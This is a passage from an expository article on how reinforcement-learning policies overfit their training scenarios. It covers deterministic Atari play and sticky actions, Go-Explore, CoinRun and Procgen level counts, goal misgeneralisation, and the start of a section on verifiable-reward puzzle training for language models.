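c · √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

of its true average. The number of policies appears only inside a logarithm, so squaring it roughly doubles the required n. Halving the permitted error quadruples n.

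Suppose a designer wants every error to be below 5% of the reward range, with 95% probability. For the gridworld's 65,536 policies, the designer would need about 3,000 scenarios. A policy with thirty weights, like the bicycle's, can take 2⁹⁶⁰ forms if each weight is a 32-bit number. That would require about 134,000 scenarios. A network with a million weights would require about 4.4 billion.

These figures are sufficient but far from necessary, since the bicycle policy did well with 30 scenarios. Shapiro (2001), in *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, says that estimates of this kind are typically too conservative for practical use. The guarantee therefore gives no practical assurance for a large network. Bartlett and Tewari's bound doesn't help either, because a fully connected network uses each weight at least once per step. This makes τ at least about as large as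 k, so the required n grows at least with the square of the number of weights.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of network size in a small simulated system. They trained each network on 128 episodes with fixed random numbers and tested it on another 128. The average gap between training and test performance was 0.20 for networks with about 66,000 parameters and 0.42 for networks with 1.1 million. The larger networks overfit more, but less than the researchers' theory allows. In that theory, the gap grows with the square root of the number of parameters if nothing else changes, which would have meant a fourfold increase here. The researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why large networks often generalise well.

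A longer search also increases the excess. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 random candidates raises it by only about a quarter, but a search that builds on its earlier successes gains much more from luck. For example, a policy might have 1,000 on-off settings that don't affect its true score but each raise or lower its training score by a small random amount. By trying each setting in turn and keeping whichever position scores higher, a search can find the policy with the highest training score out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in about 1,000 trials. If σ is again the noise in a single policy's score on one scenario, that policy's training score exceeds its true score by about 25σ with one scenario and 2.5σ with 100. For the best of 1,000 randomly chosen policies, the excess would be only 3.2σ and 0.32σ. As in the walking task, the search can detect even tiny accidental gains because the training score doesn't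 vary between repeated evaluations. A large network has far more than 1,000 settings, and long training can adjust them all.

Even a small policy class can still lead to the wrong choice. Kleywegt and Shapiro describe a choice between three options in which a rare event has a very large effect. If that event happens once in 1,001 scenarios, a sample of up to 500 can never identify the right option, because one wrong option looks best when the sample misses the event and the other looks best when the sample includes it.

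A fixed set is therefore safest when the policy has few adjustable parts, the set is large, the same random numbers affect most policies' scores in similar ways, and no rare event dominates the average. Scoring one finished policy takes much less computation than searching for it, so Kleywegt and Shapiro recommend checking the winner by re-scoring it on a larger, independent sample. They also suggest repeating the search on several independent sets and comparing the winners on that larger sample. If the winners keep getting better from one set to the next, the search is not finished. If they stop improving but still seem too far from the best achievable score, the sets are probably too small.

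## Atari games: an emulator that always behaves the same way

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, became one of the most widely used test beds in reinforcement learning. It lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, by reading the screen and choosing joystick actions. For several years, it had only one scenario per game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain why nearly every game repeated exactly in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The console had no source of randomness from which a game could seed a pseudorandom generator. A reset could still leave different values in the timers and memory, but the environment's code removed those differences, so every episode began in the same state and then depended only on the player's actions.

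A policy could therefore score well by repeating a fixed list of joystick moves. Engineers call this *open-loop* control, because nothing on the screen affects the next move. A *closed-loop* policy chooses each move based on what is happening in the game.

### The Brute

Some of the same researchers had designed an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this repetition. It stores a tree of all the action sequences it has tried, along with the rewards. One try of each action at each point in the tree is enough, because the result never changes. After an episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and updates the values along the way:

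value of an action = its reward + value of the best known action after it

The Brute gives untried actions a value of minus infinity, so every finite value is a score that it has already achieved and can achieve again. In the next episode it follows the best sequence it has found, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. The tree also contains the screens, but they add no information in a deterministic game because the actions already determine them.

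The Brute keeps its search narrow by making fewer random moves at points it has visited often. An exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a program that copied the game Frogger at every frame and tried all five actions. Moving the frog one block further, for a score of 9, took at least 1,320 more simulation steps and 23 minutes. The search for a score of 10 ran out of memory.

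In a 2015 test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then compared it with two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ), in five games. DQN uses a neural network to estimate from the screen how much reward each action will eventually bring. Sarsa(λ) makes the same kind of estimate with a simpler linear formula and hand-designed screen features. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames, and its score was the average of its last 100 episodes. They then repeated the training with *sticky actions*, which gave the environment a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the last executed action instead of carrying out the new one.

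| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

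In the deterministic games, the Brute had the best score in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it came last in all five games and lost between 62% and 96% of its score in every game except Freeway. Sarsa(λ) lost at most 19% and DQN at most 11%.

Every algorithm trained from scratch with sticky actions, so the table shows that DQN can learn to play with them, but not that a network trained on the deterministic game would still play well once they were switched on. Both learners also chose a random action 1% of the time, and such randomness can matter a lot. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) ran trained networks for 100 games each without sticky actions, and individual networks' scores still varied widely.

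### Why sticky actions break a memorised sequence

When a policy asks for a new action and keeps asking for it, the probability that the action starts exactly k frames late is

0.25ᵏ × 0.75.

The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds at 60 frames a second. A closed-loop policy can usually correct for that at its next decision, but a memorised sequence can't adjust, so its small errors add up. If the sequence contains 100 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is about three in ten trillion. The Brute can add a new branch to its tree for each delay, but it learns little from each branch because the same long history almost never occurs twice.

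An older remedy was a random idle start, in which the player does nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, before the game begins. A single memorised sequence will then often fail because the enemies are in different positions, although idling has no effect in Freeway. But there are only about thirty possible starts, and the game is still deterministic after each one, so an algorithm like the Brute can store a good sequence for every start.

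Starting from random positions in recorded human games has the same weakness, although it tests a policy in more varied situations. It also makes scores hard to compare, because a player who joins a game of Pong late can no longer win the full 21 points. In Q\*bert, a policy can trigger a bug with perfectly timed moves, and neither kind of random start prevents this.

With random frame skips, each action lasts for a random number of frames. This varies the timing throughout the game, so a memorised sequence should fail for much the same reason as with sticky actions. Machado and colleagues give no scores for the Brute under frame skips, however. A drawback of frame skips is that the policy cannot react to anything until the current action ends. Replacing some actions with random ones would also disrupt memorised play, but it can ruin good play too. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the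 character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a policy can switch to doing nothing shortly before the edge, and the character will very probably stop in time.

Training with randomness can lower the score in the original game. In an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015), which Machado and colleagues reproduce, networks trained with small disturbances did worse in the deterministic games than networks that could memorise, but they held up better once the games became random. A researcher who looked only at the deterministic scores would have chosen the less robust networks.

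Sticky actions became standard. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) turned them on by default in its training software and found that they usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow but left Rainbow ahead. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) still uses them to compare algorithms across 57 games. In its classification of random environments, *STORI* (2025) points out that sticky actions add randomness only to the parts of the game that the player's actions can influence. The levels stay the same, so a good score with sticky actions is not evidence that a policy could play a new level.

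### Go-Explore: solve the game first, add randomness later

Determinism can also help an honest search. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs a long series of correct moves to earn anything, and ordinary learning algorithms rarely got out of the first room. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, made exact repetition part of their method. Go-Explore has two phases. In the first, it builds an archive of situations by repeating these steps:

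1. Pick a situation from the archive.
2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, along with the action sequences that led to them. If a sequence reaches a known situation with a better score, it replaces the old one.

The basic version shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 grey image and counts situations as the same if their images match. Another version uses knowledge of the game, such as the character's position, the room and the number of keys held.

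The first phase produces only memorised sequences. In the second, which the researchers call *robustification*, a neural network learns to play from the screen, using those sequences as demonstrations. It starts near the end of a demonstration, and its starting point moves further back as it succeeds. This phase includes randomness, so the network has to learn what to do when the game departs from the demonstration.

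At first, that randomness consisted only of idle starts. The previous record of 11,347 points in Montezuma's Revenge came from an algorithm tested with sticky actions, and critics objected to the comparison. The team then tested the existing networks with sticky actions, and later trained new ones with them:

| Randomness in training | Randomness in testing | Montezuma's Revenge, basic version | Montezuma's Revenge, with game knowledge | Pitfall, with game knowledge |
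|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle starts | Idle starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Idle starts | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

(The team's post gives the two Montezuma's Revenge scores in the middle row in the opposite order. That is probably a slip, since it would mean that sticky actions doubled the basic version's score.)

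The middle row reports the test missing from the comparison with the Brute, using networks that could see the screen and had trained from varied starts. Delays averaging a fraction of a frame still cut the scores of the versions with game knowledge by more than three-quarters. Training with the delays recovered nearly all of the loss in Pitfall and more than half of it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Lehman and colleagues argue that if a simulator is available, only the finished policy needs to handle randomness, so adding it from the beginning makes the search harder for no reason. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, objects that researchers use Atari games to develop methods for problems where nobody can save and reload the world. He also doubts that a deterministic solution is always a good starting point. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a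 wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny one is the better target. If the archer hit the tiny one 10% of the time in a strong wind and the wide one 80% of the time, the tiny one would average 10 points a shot and the wide one 40. But every demonstration from the windless search would aim at the tiny one.

In *First return, then explore* (2021), the final paper on Go-Explore, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations help only if following them approximately still earns a high score. They say this was not a major obstacle in their games but could be elsewhere. With sticky actions in both training and testing, their robust policies beat the average human score in all 11 of the difficult games they tried. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policies averaged 43,791 points without game knowledge and over 1.7 million with it. To avoid reporting a lucky score, the team retested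 each run's best network on 1,000 new episodes. In Gravitar, the robust policies averaged 7,588 points against 13,385 for the memorised sequences, so some of what the deterministic search found did not carry over to the robust policies.

The team also built a version that needs no saved games. It trains a policy to return to each situation, so it can learn with randomness from the start. This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. The main version, using game knowledge, scored far higher, with 1.7 million and 102,571. In these two games at least, a deterministic simulator greatly helped the search, provided that the final policy trained with randomness.

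### Habits that hold only on the usual path

A policy that uses the screen as input can still depend on events following their usual course. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe one way this happens, which they call *policy confounding*. A policy that keeps to its habitual paths can come to rely on cues that are valid only on those paths.

In the researchers' main example, a simulated agent sees a green or purple signal, walks through a maze and has to choose the goal of the same colour. The right goal earns +1 and the wrong one −1, with a small penalty for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can tell the colour from its position and ignore the signal without losing any reward. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one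 path to the other, the policies could no longer choose the correct goal reliably.

Formally, confounding means that the cues a policy uses predict different rewards or next states when an experimenter intervenes than when the policy acts on its own. When the policy reaches the green goal by its own route, the reward is always +1. If an experimenter puts the agent there regardless of the signal, written do(green goal), the reward may be +1 or −1.

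More seeds would not reveal this problem. The maze has only two scenarios, green and purple, and training covers both, so the generalisation gap is zero without the ice. To reveal the problem, a tester has to push the policy off its usual path.

The learning algorithm also mattered. PPO, which learns only from recent runs of the current policy, at first improved on the icy maze, then got worse as the policy's behavior became more fixed. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, kept choosing correctly when it stored 100,000 steps but not when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones during training prevented its decline.

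Random actions did not solve a second task, where the agent must collect a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end. Training always began at the same end, so the policy could treat being near the door as proof that it had the key. It failed when the researchers started it near the door without the key. Random moves probably never produced that situation in training, but starting some training runs further along the corridor would. Random start states can therefore help here, even though they do little against the Brute. All these tasks are tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. They regard the memorised Atari sequences as one form of this problem.

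### When the player's inputs drive the random generator

A game with a random number generator can still play out the same way each time if the player's actions are the same. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play the first few hours of a 1996 Game Boy game. Wild Pokémon and especially strong attacks seem to appear at random, but the player's button presses influence the generator. Speedrunners, who try to finish the game as fast as possible, commonly exploit this. A policy could do the same by learning a series of presses that makes a strong Pokémon appear and ensures that the first attempt to catch it succeeds.

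The researchers raise this as a possibility but do not report that their policy did it. Their policy chose its actions partly at random, so its luck would have varied from run to run. If the same network always took its top-rated action from the same start, it would get the same luck every time.

In such a game, the scenario contains a start state but no separate list of random events, because the policy's own actions determine which events occur. Common random numbers are then impossible, since two policies that differ by a single button press may meet different Pokémon from then on. Ng and Jordan's scrambled gridworld had a similar drawback.

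Pleines and colleagues suggest pressing a series of random buttons after each reset. This would change the random events in every episode and disrupt any single memorised sequence. But it adds randomness only at the start, so a policy that could recognise its start from the first few encounters could still use a memorised sequence that fits. Sticky actions should be harder to exploit, because every delayed press could change the generator's later output.

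## CoinRun and Procgen: how many levels stop a policy from memorising them

Sticky actions leave a game's levels unchanged, so testing on new levels is the only way to tell whether a policy has memorised the old ones. In 2018, two research groups did this by splitting the simulator's seeds into training and test sets.

### Mazes and control tasks with separate test seeds

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) used small grid mazes in which the player collects objects that add points and avoids objects that subtract points. The seed determines the maze, and the best possible score is always 2.1. The researchers trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, on 10 to 10,000 mazes and tested them on mazes from other seeds.

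They also made scrambled training mazes, in which each object's value had a 50% chance of changing sign. The seed determined which values changed, so the same maze always had the same values, but they followed no rule that would help in another maze. A policy could score well only by memorising which objects were good in which maze.

| Training mazes | Ordinary, training score | Ordinary, held-out score | Scrambled, training score | Scrambled, held-out score |
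|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

In the ordinary mazes, every training score was perfect, so the training score alone could not distinguish a policy that had learned the game from one that had memorised ten mazes. Training on about 1,000 mazes was enough for a nearly perfect held-out score. The scrambled column shows that the same networks could have memorised 1,000 mazes, but with ordinary mazes they learned the general rule. A network that can memorise its training set will therefore not necessarily rely on memorisation.

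The researchers then tried the Atari remedies. Training with sticky actions or random starting squares raised held-out scores slightly, but the networks could still memorise scrambled mazes. The remedies also failed to detect overfitting, since policies that did badly on new mazes kept their high scores when the researchers replayed the training mazes with sticky actions or new starting squares. A delayed move puts the player a square off course, but a network that recognises the maze can carry on from there, so passing such a test shows only that the policy isn't repeating a fixed list of moves.

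Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, whose throwing-arm experiment was described earlier, found that simple control tasks need far fewer seeds. About ten were enough for Acrobot, in which a policy swings up a two-link pendulum. A policy that balanced a pole on a cart did not overfit when it received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clearly did when it received pictures of them. The number of seeds needed therefore depends on the policy's inputs as well as on the task. A policy that had to name a handwritten digit by uncovering its image patch by patch still had a generalisation gap with 10,000 training images.

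To test randomised rewards, the researchers divided the possible states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some or all of them by a random number between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. With one training seed, the networks learned the altered reward. With 100 seeds, they could not memorise all the alterations and learned the true reward instead. But when the researchers altered all three regions, performance on the cart task collapsed even with 100 seeds.

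Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute this to the networks' limited capacity. The inputs may matter too, because the cart's four numbers, like the dispatcher's queue lengths, reveal little about which seed is in use, whereas a picture of a maze usually identifies it.

### CoinRun: one seed, one level

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the game CoinRun to measure how many training levels it takes to stop a policy from memorising them (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past pits, saws and moving monsters. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward. A generator uses a seed to choose each level's difficulty, from 1 to 3, and then the number and size of its sections and the obstacles in them. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are 2³² seeds.

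The researchers trained policies with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which every episode had a new seed. Each policy trained for 256 million steps. With unlimited levels, a policy played about two million different ones in that time, so a policy with only 100 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two kinds of network, averaged over five repetitions.

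| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, held-out | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

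With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points and solved two-thirds of new levels. For comparison, in a later version of CoinRun, a policy trained without any view of the screen could get the coin in about half of new levels. With 4,000 levels, the gap was 1.8 points for the deeper network and 11.8 for the three-layer one. The three-layer network needed 16,000 levels to bring its gap below two points.

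The required number also varied greatly between games. In mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, where the policy could see only its immediate surroundings, the deeper network with an added memory still had a gap of almost 12 points with 16,000 levels. The gap fell to about one point at 64,000 and disappeared at 128,000. (The smallest mazes measure three squares by three, so different seeds must sometimes have produced the same one; the next section deals with such duplicates.)

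A larger training set can raise even the training score. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over the platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Over the same range, the held-out score rose from 2.2 to 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set works as an unplanned curriculum, because it contains enough easy levels to teach skills that also help in hard ones, whereas memorising one level doesn't help with the next.

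### Procgen: sixteen games

One game is limited evidence, so some of the same researchers built Procgen, a set of sixteen games that includes CoinRun (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). In *procedural generation*, an algorithm produces each level from a seed, instead of a person designing it by hand. The games include mazes, a shooter, a heist with locks and keys, and a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. Once the seed has determined the level, nothing else in the game is random.

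The Procgen researchers trained policies for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The policies overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain size, larger sets also raised the training score in many of the games, as they had in the harder CoinRun. The researchers also trained on a single difficult level in each of eight games. PPO never earned any reward on these levels, because a player that starts with random moves almost never reaches the goal.

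Another experiment imitated Atari by starting every episode on the same first level and moving to the next level in a fixed order whenever the policy finished one. Most policies became competent at the first several levels, which looked like steady progress, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Tests on levels drawn at random from the whole generator showed that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

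Procgen became a standard test with two fixed training-set sizes, 500 levels on the hard setting and 200 on the easy one. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because policies only begin to generalise at about that size, which makes differences between training methods visible. That number is a poor choice when the goal is a good policy. When the generator is available, using a new seed for every episode takes almost no extra work, and in CoinRun it gave both networks their best held-out scores.

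### Larger networks, regularisation and noise

Larger networks generalised better in these games, although the theory in the PEGASUS section suggests that a larger network needs more scenarios. Wang and colleagues' results from a small simulated system did match the theory. In CoinRun, the deeper network closed its generalisation gap with fewer levels. Procgen provides a cleaner comparison, because the researchers widened the layers of one design by factors of two and four, giving about four and sixteen times as many parameters. After training on 500 levels, the wider networks did better on held-out levels, and they also learned faster.

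In Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues' mazes, a larger convolutional network memorised scrambled levels better than a smaller one, scoring 1.6 rather than 1.2 with 10,000 of them, but did no worse on new ordinary mazes. The kinds of pattern a network learns easily seem to matter more here than how much it can store. After training on 1,000 mazes, a fully connected network, which has no built-in tendency to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, scored 1.6 on held-out mazes, while the convolutional network scored 2.0.

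Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also tested standard remedies for overfitting on 500 CoinRun levels:

- a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network
- data augmentation, in this case covering random rectangles of the picture with random colours

Each regularisation method improved results on held-out levels, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using one of them, possibly because they address much the same weakness.

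Noise in the actions helped more than any of these. Replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones worked about as well as rewarding it for keeping its choices varied. These results seem to conflict with the disappointing results of sticky actions in the mazes, but the games and the kinds of noise were different. The CoinRun policies with noise trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison between them isn't quite even. Neither study supports using noise as a substitute for testing on new levels.

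### Why the best policy for the training levels can be a poor choice

Training on more levels helps a network read new screens correctly. A network trained on few levels will sometimes misread them, and what the policy does then matters a great deal. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it can read only 80% of new maps, looking through the windows would be the better policy for new zoos, even though it is worse in every training zoo.

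The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But a robot with little training can't be sure what the map means. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as if it were a hidden part of the world. Let D be everything that the training levels reveal, and let M be one possible version of the whole game, unseen levels included, that is consistent with D. The best policy for new levels maximises

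E[J_M(θ) | D],

its average score over all the versions M, weighted by how probable each is given D. The policy cannot observe which M is the real one. Problems in which the policy can't see everything relevant are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The researchers call this one an *epistemic POMDP* because what is missing is knowledge. Ordinary training instead looks for the best policy on the levels it has, as if they settled how every other level works.

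To test the idea, they turned image recognition into a game. The policy sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A policy trained with DQN always gave the same answer to the same picture. That is ideal on the training pictures, where the first answer is correct, but when the policy misread a new picture, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended. Two variants performed equally well in training and better on new pictures. After a first mistake, one guessed at random and the other tried the remaining answers in order of confidence.

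An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and an episode ends after 100 guesses. Always answering "shirt" costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 points on average. Answering "shirt" and then "coat" costs 0.2. A policy without memory can't know what it has already tried, so its best option is to choose at random each time. If it says "shirt" with probability q, the expected number of wrong guesses is very nearly

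0.8 × (1/q − 1) + 0.2 × (1/(1 − q) − 1).

This is smallest at q = 2/3, where it equals 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in general, the best probability for each answer is proportional to the square root of its probability of being right.

The same reasoning explains why noise sometimes helps and why it is unreliable. A policy that varies its actions can escape a mistake it would otherwise repeat. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the policy should be. It should walk straight to the exit of a familiar maze but may need to explore an unfamiliar one. Adding the same noise everywhere during training doesn't account for this difference, and the researchers prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

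They also built a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels. Each policy is trained on its usual reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy. LEEP forms the combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling the results to sum to one. When the four disagree, the combined policy spreads its probability over several actions.

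With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With 50 maze levels, PPO's held-out score fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so having four networks does not fully explain LEEP's advantage. The researchers acknowledge that four samples only crudely represent what the training levels leave uncertain.

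### Comparing the gap with random play

The generalization gap measures how much of its training score a policy loses on new levels, but not whether the remaining score is better than random play. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* therefore compares trained policies with a random policy on the same levels, using eight Procgen games with 200 training levels each.

The clearest correction concerns Heist, which gives 10 points for a solved level and nothing otherwise. After 8 million steps of training, the policies averaged 2.88 on held-out levels, while random play averaged 3.15. Longer runs of 25 million steps raised the training score to 6.94, about twice the random score on those levels, but the held-out score was still only 3.00. These policies had learned something about their 200 training levels but did no better than chance on others. The longer runs also used larger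 batches, so the extra steps may not account for the whole change. Heist is also one of the three games in which LEEP beat PPO, and knowing the random score makes that improvement easier to interpret.

The policy mentioned near the start that did well only when it sampled its actions was playing Miner, a digging game. It may have failed with top-rated actions because it got stuck repeating a mistake, as in the clothing game, but the experiment does not establish that cause. In FruitBot, however, where a robot collects fruit, top-rated actions scored higher than sampling in all six runs.

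Even the choice of test levels can affect a conclusion. Procgen draws a different subset of test levels each time unless the tester sets a seed. In Heist, a comparison of two network designs was statistically significant on one draw of levels but not on another, with the same trained networks. The paper recommends seeding the draw and averaging results over several draws. Its policies had little training by Procgen standards, so the exact scores reflect small training budgets more than the best that PPO can do.

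### The coin that never moves

All these counts assume that the training and test levels come from the same generator. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues also tested their policies on levels designed by people. How well the policies did on those levels depended heavily on the generator's design.

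CoinRun's generator barely varies one important feature, the coin's position. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network needed to close its gap, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the policies still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

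The reward was correct, since reaching the end without the coin earned nothing. But on every training level, a policy trying to "get the coin" would behave the same way and earn the same reward as one trying to "go to the right". More levels from that generator would contain no evidence against "go to the right", and testing on held-out levels from it would not reveal the problem.

It was also unclear which wrong goal the policy had learned. PPO trains a second output, called the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible, which suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

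A policy that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so a moderately good score can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their policy got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The difference is too large to be chance, but they suggest the policy did better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one recorded level, the policy jumps against the right wall while the coin is in plain view behind it.

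Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary algorithm. It used unrewarded play from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right. A person then picked the correct candidate, and a policy trained on it got the coin 71.7% of the time. A policy trained on the average of the two, without human input, got it 65.4% of the time. Averaging hedges between explanations that fit the training levels equally well, much as Ghosh and colleagues recommend. But both policies had an advantage over the ordinary one because they could practise on levels where the coin had moved.

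### How often the coin has to move

The direct remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that doing so in more levels helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, saw the same failure with a fixed coin, then varied its position within the rightmost 20% of every level. The resulting policy could find coins anywhere.

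Such a small amount of variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it too learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a small region around the corner, the mouse improved but kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the target was always a yellow line, so no amount of training could show the policy whether colour or shape defined the target. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, the policy usually went for the gem.

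In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller shares than the CoinRun experiments had. In their version of the mouse task, the cheese is in the top left corner except in a share α of levels. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the policies on levels with the cheese elsewhere. Ordinary training failed until α was around 10%, both in this task and in a game with keys and chests, where the policy could learn to collect keys it did not need. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

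The generator made new levels for every batch, so even with a small α, training kept including levels with the cheese in a new place. The policy could still ignore them because they contributed so little to the average reward. Suppose each level's total reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the usual levels and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best achievable. If training stops within ε of the best average and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the corner policy, but it won't necessarily.

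This makes the 2% from CoinRun a result about one game rather than a safe minimum. A designer can raise the share directly, or use a method that selects levels where the policy scores far below the best possible score (see the section on rare and worst-case scenarios). Selection alone can't help if the generator never moves the coin, so a person or a level-editing program first has to produce a level where going right doesn't also get the coin.

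## Language models trained on generated puzzles

Developers also train language models on generated scenarios, usually puzzles. The model is the policy. It reads a puzzle and writes an answer, and a program checks the answer and returns the reward. This is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it may need far fewer scenarios than the networks that learned CoinRun from scratch. But its designers still need to know how many distinct scenarios their seeds produce, which can be far fewer than the number of seeds.

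### From a seed to a reward

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, build each kind of puzzle from a generator, a text template and a verifier. For a sorting puzzle, one round of training goes like this:

1. The generator draws a list of numbers from a seed.
2. The template turns the list into an instruction to sort it.
3. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
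4. The verifier sorts the list with an ordinary program and compares the results.
5. The training algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

For the last step, a common algorithm called GRPO gives an answer with reward r the weight

(r − average reward on this puzzle) / (standard deviation of the rewards on this puzzle).

Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same puzzle, just as Mao and colleagues' dispatcher training compared attempts at the same scenario. If all the answers earn the same reward, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

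The verifier doesn't have to be able to solve the puzzle. For Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a complete grid, and the verifier only checks that the model's answer follows the rules. For calculus, the generator differentiates a function, and the model has to recover the original.

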